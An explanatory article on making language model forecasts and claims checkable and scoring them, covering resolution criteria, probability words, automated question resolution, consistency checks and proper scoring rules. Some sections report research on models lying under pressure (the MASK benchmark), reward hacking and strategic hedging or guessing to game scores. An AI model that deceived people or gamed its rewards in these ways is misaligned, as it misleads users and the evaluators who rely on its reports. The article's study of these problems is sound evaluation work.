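# Turning language model claims into checkable commitments and scoring them against reality

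## What turns a model's statement into a checkable commitment

People use language models to answer questions, summarise evidence and predict events. Much of the output is true and some is false, and the only way to find out how much is to compare it with the world. Ordinary prose often makes that comparison impossible. A checkable commitment is a statement recorded together with what would make it true or false, how sure the speaker is, and how and when somebody will decide. To get commitments instead of ordinary text, researchers write questions with fixed rules for the outcome, ask models for probabilities, enter them in forecasting tournaments, check long answers claim by claim, and ask for citations. Many then use the scores to train the models. It is not yet known whether this training makes models more truthful or only teaches them to commit to less.

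### From a vague sentence to a commitment

Suppose that in December 2025 someone asks a language model about Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, and the model outputs, "The company will probably go public soon." Almost any outcome is consistent with this sentence, because "soon" could mean three years and "probably" allows for the company never going public. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction, pointed out the same problem with pundits' predictions in a class that Edge (2015) transcribed. Pundits describe a vivid scenario but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy.

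The event must be defined first. A company usually goes public through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to investors at large, but it can also list its existing shares directly or merge with a shell company that already trades. Good Judgment Open's *Will shares of Anthropic trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, requires the shares themselves to trade, by any of these three routes, and excludes tokens and derivatives.

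How a rule defines an event can decide whether a prediction counts as correct. Prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, have used different rules for the same company. The rule in Solflare's *When will Anthropic officially announce an IPO?* is met once the US regulator declares the registration document effective, the offering has a price, or an exchange has assigned a ticker. The rule in Struct's *Will Anthropic IPO by September 15, 2026?* requires shares to be listed and open for trading. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on Wednesday 18 November 2026 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and trading opened on Thursday (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). A prediction that Anthropic would IPO by midnight on Wednesday would therefore be correct under Solflare's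 rule but wrong under Struct's.

Even with the event defined, the sentence needs a deadline, because without one the event could always still happen and the sentence could never turn out false. In Orrery's *Anthropic IPO by __?*, traders at one point before the listing put the chance of an IPO at 14% by the end of September 2026, 72% by the end of October and 82% by the end of December. A reader who took "soon" to mean by the end of October would have called the model wrong, while one who took it to mean by the end of the year would have called it right.

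Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to turn eleven expressions such as "probably" into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their numbers were mostly close to averages from 20 earlier studies of human readers. They differed from people on "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The human average is misleading, though, because people's readings of the word cluster near zero and near fifty.

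Other expressions have steadier meanings, but these still shift with context. The pooled human studies in *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) put "very likely" at 85%, "quite likely" at 72% and "somewhat likely" at 59%. Yet according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same phrase as a higher probability when that type of event is common or when its consequences are more severe. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* recounts how an adviser wrote that the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance". He later explained that he had meant 25%, but President Kennedy took the phrase more favourably. Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed a chart that tied words to numbers, but his effort failed because of the agency's inertia and bad incentives, according to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*.

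The model has to give a probability, such as 70%. A single outcome cannot show whether 70% was right, but a proper scoring rule can measure accuracy over many forecasts. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

A commitment names a deciding source because two people can still disagree about whether the event happened. The rule that Struct reproduces relies on company filings and exchange notices, but also allows a consensus of credible reporting. Solflare instead lists eight news organisations. The rule in Struct also specifies in advance that the answer is no if a company that is already public buys Anthropic.

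The last part is a dated record. Good Judgment Open shows a crowd forecast of 59%, up nine points in 24 hours, so the same crowd stood at 50% a day earlier. Without a timestamp nobody knows which figure to score. And anyone can announce 99% once the shares are trading. The finished commitment might look like this:

> This forecast was recorded on 5 December 2025. There is a 70% probability that shares of Anthropic will trade on a public exchange before 1 January 2027, through an IPO, a direct listing or a merger with a listed shell company. Tokens and derivatives do not count. The outcome will be determined from company filings and exchange notices or, failing those, a consensus of credible news reports.

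It came true on 19 November 2026.

Some statements are hard to check even when they contain a date. In November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that the company expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). There is no agreed public sign that a company is ready, and a company can be ready and never list. An evaluator could rewrite the statement as "OpenAI's shares will trade before 1 January 2028", but Brockman did not commit to that. If evaluators reword a model's statement afterwards in the same way, the score partly measures their interpretation of it. It is safer to ask the model for the event, the date and the number at the outset.

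### When the answer becomes available

Commitments also differ in when somebody can check them. Some have a known answer from the start. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. When the grader already has the answer, scoring is immediate and takes little effort, so a researcher can repeat the test thousands of times. However, the answer may also be in the model's training text, in which case the test measures recall.

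Factual claims in free-form text don't come with reference answers. If a model writes an essay on poverty and mentions that the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020, a person or another program has to pick out the claim, find the official figure (11.4%) and compare the two. Most of the work is finding the evidence, which may be missing or contradictory. A long answer contains dozens of such claims, so researchers usually split it into atomic claims, short statements that can each be judged true or false separately.

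The answer to a forecasting question can't be looked up or leaked in advance, because it doesn't exist yet. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives an example from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters had to say whether violence in the South China Sea would cause at least one death during 2013. The question specifies a place, a year and a threshold, so the forecasts can be checked, but only once the outcome is known.

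A question can move from one group to another. Answering the Anthropic question required a forecast until 19 November 2026 but now requires a news search, and a model whose training text includes that week's news may reproduce the answer from memory. An evaluator can therefore use the date on the record to tell what sort of ability the score reflects.

Some statements don't fit this scheme. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how minimum wage laws affect unemployment, a question on which informed people hold contradictory views without any of them making an obvious error. The paper suggests penalising overconfident answers to such questions and allowing suitably tentative ones. Whether an answer is suitably tentative is a judgement about tone, which no outcome will settle.

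### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty, which everyday speech tends to merge. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. They also call a system "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs is not. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, "truthful" instead means asserting only what one believes, which is honesty in the sense used here.

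A score against reality compares a model's statement with the outcome and ignores what the model believed. If a model's internal estimate of an event is 40% but it outputs 70%, and the event happens, it scores better than if it had honestly reported 40%. Similarly, a false statement gets the same score whether it was a lie or an ordinary mistake.

To measure honesty, an evaluator needs separate evidence of what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) defined a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. They first gave the model a reason to state something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, added two indirect yes-or-no questions, and counted a lie when the statement made under pressure conflicted with the belief.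 Across models of early 2025, accuracy correlated strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall as computing power rose (−0.60). These results are weak evidence about current models. Accuracy and honesty still need separate tests, because a test of accuracy alone would have ranked the larger models as better behaved.

The other way to get honest statements is to give the model an incentive to make them. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting the believed probability earns the best expected score, so a model trained to maximise that score should report what it believes. This holds only if the training worked and no other reward, such as one for pleasing the user, favours a different answer. Even then, the evaluator can only infer that the model is honest.

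Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard, partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also worry about what they call strategic delusion, where a system can come to believe a falsehood because training rewards stating it and also checks that statements match beliefs. They point out that their definitions still have a gap, because a system that makes no statements and holds no beliefs passes all of these tests.

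### Hedging

Silence is the extreme case of hedging, which here means avoiding a bad score by committing to less. It takes three forms.

A model can hedge by giving the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen, before considering the details of the case. If it rains on three days in ten in some town, the base rate of rain there is 30%. That is about the best forecast anyone can make for a particular day next year, but a model that also outputs 30% for tomorrow, when there is a storm on the radar, is hedging. If it outputs 30% every day for a year, its forecasts will roughly match the frequency of rain, but they won't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

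A model can also decline to answer, and whether it should depends on its confidence and the penalty for a wrong answer. *Reinforced Hesitation*, the training method in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer, where the designer chooses λ. With a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 3, the threshold is 75%, so a model with a 60% chance of being right should say "I don't know", but doing so at 95% would be hedging.

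Finally, a model can make fewer claims or vaguer ones. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A blind guess at the season is about ninety times as likely to be right as a blind guess at the day, but it gives the reader correspondingly less information.

Some questions have no available answer however capable the model, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes, and a model is then right to admit ignorance. The usual way of grading models discourages this. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that signals uncertainty correctly and never invents facts, and a second model that is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", the second model scores higher. The same researchers made this case again in *Nature*,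 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

A vague answer is hedging, rather than honest uncertainty, when the model had grounds to commit to more. "Sometime in autumn" is the right answer from a model that has evidence only for the season, but an evasion from one that could have given the date. Anthropic draws a similar line in its document, where it asks for uncertainty that matches the evidence and treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty. An evaluator can't tell the two apart from the wording alone, because it is the same in both cases.

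### When the score becomes a reward

The distinction matters more once developers train on the score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training process adjusts the model's internal settings to make higher-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model tends towards whatever behaviour scored highly, including behaviour the reward's designers didn't anticipate.

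Training can make a model more cautious where instructions fail. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that leading models barely changed their behaviour when the prompt announced a penalty for errors, whereas training with different values of λ produced models with different degrees of caution. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the size of the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer invented answers. The designer therefore chooses how cautious the model will be, so a drop in false statements after such training does not by itself mean that the model has become better at telling what it knows from what it does not.

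Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Evans and colleagues warned that a system trained to maximise clicks on headlines could end up producing falsehoods that attract clicks, perhaps without its developers noticing. Reward hacking can also occur without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a procedure that generates multiple answers and keeps the one that an imperfect automatic judge scores highest. As the number of answers grew, the true quality of the chosen answer eventually fell, because the procedure increasingly selected answers the judge had overrated.

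Vagueness can be a way to game a reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images and bases the reward on a judge's comparison of individual claims, which a model could exploit by hedging most of what it writes. The method therefore allows one hedge per 90 words without penalty and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra hedge. Two extra hedges leave 82% of the reward, and five leave 61%. But the penalty depends only on the number of hedges and the length of the description, so it treats a model describing a blurred photograph, where the hedges may well be accurate, the same as one that hedges only to be safe.

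## Writing questions that can be resolved

Hedging is hard to penalise fairly once a model has written its answer. A forecasting question avoids this problem by fixing the terms beforehand, so the model only has to supply a probability. A question is well written if two strangers who read it after the deadline would independently record the same outcome.

A resolvable question usually needs an event, a deadline and a source that will decide the answer. If the event comes in degrees, the question also needs a threshold. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether US consumer prices will have risen by 4.0% or more over twelve months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 report. This leaves much less room for disagreement than asking whether inflation was "high". The wording is still slightly ambiguous,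 because the "March 2026 report" could be the one about March or the one published in March, which covers February.

### The India–Russia payment question

Vladimir Putin visited New Delhi for an annual summit in December 2025. Western sanctions had made it hard for Russian firms to use SWIFT, the messaging network behind most international bank transfers, and news reports before the visit suggested that India and Russia might link their own payment systems. A reader might have predicted that "India and Russia will set up a way to pay each other without SWIFT". Turtel and colleagues' appendix contains a resolvable version of this prediction, dated 4 December 2025.

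| Part | What the question specifies |
|---|---|
| Event | A joint statement from the summit, or a bilateral agreement issued during or immediately after it, announces a payment system in national currencies that works outside SWIFT |
| Threshold | The system is ready for use or in active deployment; "under discussion" is not enough |
| Deadline | 15 January 2026 |
| Deciding source | Official releases from the Indian Ministry of External Affairs or the Kremlin |
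| Annulment | No rule |

The summit's joint statement, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2025), is dated the next day. In it, the two governments agreed to "continue jointly developing" systems for settling trade in national currencies and to keep consulting about connecting their payment networks. Neither commitment amounts to a system that is ready for use, so the statement suggests that the question should resolve to "no". A careful resolver would also check the summit's other agreements, because they count under the criteria too.

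People would have disagreed about whether the loose prediction came true. Interfax (2025) reported that after the talks Putin announced that national currencies already accounted for 96% of commercial transactions between the two countries. One person could take this as proof that a way round SWIFT existed, while another could read the joint statement and conclude that the work was unfinished. With the phrase "ready for use" and the list of official sources, both know which evidence to use.

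The question still has weak spots. Its headline refers to a "new" mechanism, but the criteria don't require anything new. Special rupee accounts for trade with Russia already existed, so a statement confirming their use might have met the criteria without matching the headline. The criteria also don't cover a summit that never takes place. If Putin had cancelled, one resolver would have recorded no, because no statement appeared. Another might have annulled the question, so that no forecast on it counted. One more sentence in the criteria would have covered this case.

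Handling edge cases mostly means imagining how an event could partly happen. In the same appendix, a question about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine requires a written agreement signed by representatives of both governments. Informal understandings and pauses in the fighting declared by only one side don't count.

### Questions that models write and resolve

Writing criteria like these by hand is slow, and an evaluator needs hundreds of questions to tell two good forecasters apart. The easiest way to automate the work is to take a regularly published data series, such as a share price or a temperature record, and ask whether the next value will exceed some number. The benchmark ForecastBench gets part of its questions this way. The data series already provides a source and a publication date, but many of the resulting questions are trivial or have correlated answers.

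To get more varied questions, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. For each text, a model with web search drafted up to seven rough questions, and another model added precise criteria. Without search, models wrote questions such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025, when it had already been delayed to 2026. Other models then graded each question on its quality, its ambiguity and whether a model could later resolve it. Only questions with top marks on all three were kept. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 of 14,073 questions were left.

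Other researchers work from events that have already happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had a model turn news articles into questions whose answers were already known. Articles mostly report things that happened, so nearly all the answers would have been yes. To correct for this, a model swapped in other people, places or organisations while keeping the theme. Turtel and colleagues instead build each question from information available before a cutoff date. A separate resolver decides the outcome from later reports, without seeing the forecast. The researchers discard any question the resolver cannot settle unambiguously.

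Bosse and colleagues resolved their questions with three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 when the three disagreed, which happened on 131 questions. To measure the error rate, they paid an expert forecaster to resolve a random 100 by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each. The automatic outcome was wrong for four: one yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and two questions should have been annulled. From this they estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Paleka and colleagues put the error rate of their news-based outcomes below 5%.

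The expert would also have annulled three of the 100 questions, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the named sources never published the figure. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% and compare it favourably with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. But their range runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the automatically generated questions are better. Outside experts who read 149 of the automatically generated questions rated 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 16.8% trivial or uninteresting. An ambiguous question doesn't always need annulling, because the answer may turn out to be the same under every reading.

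The automatic resolvers did worst when they had to show that something obscure had not happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, but the addition of at least five Venezuela-related names to the US Treasury's sanctions list might not be. The Gemini models got the sanctions question wrong because they treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened. They also struggled with databases that require filling in a form. On a question about road-safety grants, Gemini found a "last updated" date in the right period on the current web page and did not check further. Opus 4.5 either found archived copies of the page or recognised that it could not verify the answer, depending on the prompt. On their own, the Gemini models would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions.

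### What a 5% error in outcomes does to a score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so one wrongly recorded outcome can give a good forecast a bad score.

If a forecaster's probabilities match the true frequencies, a forecast of *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*) on average when the resolver records outcomes correctly. If the resolver reverses 5% of outcomes at random, the errors add 0.05 × (2*p* − 1)² to that average.

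| Stated probability | Average score, correct outcomes | Average score, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.122 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.050 |

Resolution errors worsen the scores of confident forecasts but don't affect a forecaster who always answers 50%. They can also reverse a ranking. If an event is certain, a forecaster who gives it 100% scores 0.0500 on average against the faulty record, which is worse than the 0.0475 scored by one who gives it 95%. The resolver's errors therefore reward slight hedging.

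For comparison, the two best models in Bosse and colleagues' test scored 0.134 and 0.149, a gap of 0.015. The errors affect the same questions for both models, so they distort the gap much less than they distort either score. Only half of the mistakes in the hand-checked sample were reversed outcomes, and at a 2% rate the additions in the table would be two-fifths as large.

In practice, resolution errors are not random. If a resolver records "no" whenever a search finds nothing, a forecaster that relies on the same kind of search may make the same mistakes and score higher because of them. Evaluators can detect this only by checking a sample of resolutions by hand, with particular attention to obscure events.

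### Words in place of numbers

All of this assumes that the forecaster gave a number. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled an intelligence estimate of March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. He then drew up a chart that put "almost certain" at 93%, "probable" at 75% and "probably not" at 30%, each with a margin. With these margins, "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%, so an analyst who thought the probability was 15% had no expression to use.

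Readers interpret some probability words more consistently than others. In a CIA survey, 83% of analysts put "likely" within ten percentage points of 70%, but only 49% put "serious possibility" within ten points of its most common reading.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 interpreted 12 of 17 expressions of uncertainty differently from people, and that the medians for "likely" were 15 points apart. The newer models that Petridis and colleagues tested are mostly closer to people, but they still attach somewhat higher numbers to most expressions, including "unlikely". People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' to about 96. A patient who reads in a model's answer that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore picture a lower risk than the model attaches to the word.

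That conclusion assumes that a model converts numbers to words on the same scale it uses to convert words back to numbers. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a matching word, and then asking in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano's differed by 27 points, which is worse than the 25-point error from answering 50 every time.

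If a claim uses a word instead of a number, and the evaluator scores it as *r* when the right probability is *q*, the expected Brier score worsens by (*r* − *q*)². For example, Kent's "probable" covers both 65% and 85%. If the right probability is either of those, reading the word as 75% raises the expected score by 0.01, which is two-thirds of the gap between Bosse and colleagues' two best models.

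*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) measured how accuracy changed when 888,328 human forecasts from the IARPA tournament were rounded to the scales that intelligence analysts use. These scales have seven bands for probability words, three for confidence levels and two for verbs such as "we assess". Accuracy consistently fell, even though rounding could have helped by pulling extreme forecasts towards the middle, since people tend to be overconfident.

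When a model's finished report uses words like "likely" and "may", an evaluator has no good way to recover the probabilities behind them. A table that converts the words to probabilities adds errors that are not the model's. Asking the model for probabilities afterwards produces new forecasts, which it may make after seeing the report and perhaps later news.

### Claims that resolve late or never

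Even if a prediction has a number and clear criteria, an evaluator can't score it until the outcome is known. A forecast for 2040 can be resolved, but by then nobody will be using the model that made it.

Conditional questions are also difficult because they can be scored only if the condition comes true. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asks whether, if the US government shuts down in the last months of 2025, at least three states will pay to keep national parks open. If there is no shutdown, the resolver has to annul the question. Prediction markets must refund their traders in such cases, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives as one reason they have been slow to offer conditional questions. When a condition has a one-in-ten chance of coming true, an evaluator needs about ten questions to get one that can be scored. AI forecasters, at least, will answer as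 many as they are given.

Causal claims never resolve directly. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic win in the 2026 elections would harm the economy. A forecaster could correctly say that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and would then persist into 2027. This conditional forecast would be right even if the election result had no effect on the economy. Scoring the causal claim would require observing 2027 under both election results.

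One way to estimate the effect of an election result is to combine many conditional forecasts that hold other circumstances fixed, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but feasible for a model. This method doesn't show whether the resulting estimate is right. To test models on causal questions, the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can observe what happens with and without the change as often as they like. How far skill at forecasting a game carries over to elections is still unknown.

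### Checking forecasts against each other

An evaluator can find errors in a model's forecasts before any outcome is known by checking whether the forecasts contradict each other. Paleka and colleagues asked models logically related questions in separate queries and checked whether the answers obeyed the laws of probability. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. The probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. For example, if a model gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning, and a market crash a 40% chance if they win, it must give a 20% chance to a Democratic win followed by a crash.

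Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election and trades at those prices. The trader sells the model two contracts for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the first party wins and the other paying $1 if the second does. The trader takes in $1.20 and pays out at most $1, gaining at least 20 cents whoever wins.

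The researchers' own measure uses a market in which prices move as people trade. If a model gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

On this measure, probabilities of 60% and 60% score 0.041. A score of 0.01 or more counts as a violation, and 50% and 60% score about that. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% miss 100% by ten points, just as 50% and 60% do, but they score 0.057.

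OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the rule about opposites on 58% of the questions taken from forecasting sites, and gave clearly different probabilities for two wordings of the same question on 56%. Current models may do much better. The more lasting result is that forecasters who contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate. Across the forecasters tested, the overall measure of contradiction had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the questions made from news. The rule about conditional probabilities had the highest correlation on the forecasting-site questions, at 0.92. The rule about opposites was an unreliable predictor, and on the news questions the forecasters who followed it more closely were, if anything, less accurate (−0.36).

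Stronger models are better at both tasks, which explains part of the link. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. There were also few forecasters, so a correlation of 0.92 should be treated with caution.

Consistent forecasts can all be wrong. A model that gives 90% to the losing party and 10% to the winner still obeys the rule. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts a model's answers to remove contradictions. Its forecasts became more consistent on the targeted rules but did not reliably become more accurate.

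A forecaster can also appear consistent by hedging. One that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten consistency rules in the paper. It fails the conditional rules because they multiply probabilities, and 50% of 50% is 25%, not the 50% it answered. Anyone who rewards a model for consistency needs to include those rules, or the model could earn the reward by answering 50% every time.

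A contradiction is still proof of a mistake. If a model gives both parties a 60% chance of winning, at least one of the forecasts is too high by ten points or more, whoever wins. For long-range questions, contradictions may be the only evidence of error available for years. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks for contradictions, built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Researchers will then be able to see whether the models with the fewest contradictions were also the most accurate.

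## Scoring a probability against an outcome

Once a question resolves, an evaluator needs a rule for turning the forecast probability and the yes-or-no outcome into a score. The choice of rule matters because some rules reward a forecaster for reporting a probability other than its actual estimate.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The simplest rule counts a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. If a model's actual estimate of an event's probability is 80%, its expected accuracy by that estimate is 80% whether it reports 51%, 80% or 100%, so the rule neither penalizes nor rewards honest reporting. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) advise against using this kind of accuracy as the main measure.

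Another simple rule awards points equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This is worse, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with a fair die. The chance of a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who reports 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while one who reports 5% earns 0.80 and one who reports 0% earns 0.83. If an event has probability *p*, a forecast of *q* earns *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) on average. This average is linear in *q*, so the best report is 0% or 100% unless *p* is exactly 50%.

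The Brier score squares the error, which bends the line into a curve with its lowest point in the right place. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The proof assumes that the forecast does not change the chance of the event.

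The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better, as with the Brier score, though Metaculus and many papers drop the minus sign so that higher is better. The expected score is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope is zero only when *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which again requires *q* = *p*, so the log score is strictly proper too.

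The two scores differ most when a forecaster calls something nearly impossible and it happens.

| Forecast of an event that happens | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1.000 | infinite |

If an event happens, a 1% forecast already receives nearly the maximum Brier penalty, so lowering it to 0.1% adds almost nothing. The log penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, and Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

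The choice of scoring rule affects how much a forecaster gains from getting small risks right. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a model reports 0.1%. On average, this error worsens the Brier score by 0.00008 and the log score by 0.014. Reporting 40% for an event with a 50% chance worsens them by 0.010 and 0.020. Understating the rare risk tenfold is therefore penalized about 1/120 as much as the second error under the Brier score, but about 70% as much under the log score. An evaluator who cares about rare disasters has a good reason to prefer the log score.

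The drawback of the log score is that one wrongly recorded outcome can ruin it. Paleka and colleagues calculated this effect for questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the resolver records the wrong outcome for 5% of questions, a forecaster who never goes below 9% or above 91% gets a better expected log score than one who reports every true probability, though by less than 1%. Slight hedging also improves the expected Brier score.

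Rescaling a proper score can make it improper. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. They argued that the index must be strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the unsquared error, which makes it the same straight-line rule that fails for the die. The Forecasting Research Institute, which publishes the index, agreed and issued a correction. The index still ranks forecasters correctly once the outcomes are known, but the proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score applies to the Brier score, not the index.

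### Splitting the Brier score

An average Brier score does not reveal whether a forecaster knew much about the events or just faced easy questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

To calculate the parts, the evaluator groups forecasts by their stated probability. Let *f* be the probability stated in a group, *g* the share of events in that group that happened, and *b* the share of all events that happened. Calibration error is the average of (*f* − *g*)² over all forecasts, and discrimination is the average of (*g* − *b*)² over all forecasts. Base-rate uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions. Murphy called discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question.

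In the test set that Turtel and colleagues used, 28.5% of events happened. Imagine three forecasters answering 1,000 questions with the same base rate. The first hedges by answering 28.5% every time. The second sorts the questions into 500 likelier ones, of which half come true, and 500 less likely ones, of which 7% come true, and answers 50% and 7% accordingly. The third sorts them equally well but is overconfident and answers 65% and 2%.

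| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 28.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 50% or 7% | 0 | 0.046 | 0.204 | 0.158 |
| 65% or 2% | 0.013 | 0.046 | 0.204 | 0.170 |

The forecaster who always answers 28.5% is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular event, so calibration alone can't show that a forecaster knows anything beyond the base rate. The overconfident forecaster is worse calibrated but still more accurate, because its knowledge improves its accuracy more than its exaggeration reduces it. A forecaster who gives every event the same probability doesn't need to know the exact frequency in advance. In Turtel and colleagues' training questions, 27.0% of events happened, and a model that had learned only that number would also have scored 0.204 on the test set.

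Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster that gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five wins, so events given 10% happened 20% of the time, and this forecaster is less well calibrated. Both proper scores still favour the informed forecaster, with a Brier score 14% lower and a log score 43% lower.

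Real forecasts show the same tension between calibration and knowledge. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no access to news. Claude Opus's Brier score improved from 0.207 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024, which its training text could cover, to 0.193 on questions from mid-2025 onwards, which it was less likely to have read about, even though its discrimination fell from 0.048 to 0.034. The score improved because its calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.012, and because outcomes in the later set were more one-sided, which cut base-rate uncertainty from 0.233 to 0.215. The error ranges for the two periods overlap, so the shift is suggestive but not certain.

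Li and colleagues also found that the four Claude models' errors became more alike on the later questions, with the average correlation rising from 0.53 to 0.75. They interpret this as a shared habit of hedging towards the base rate. However, models that lack the same news would make similar mistakes even without this habit.

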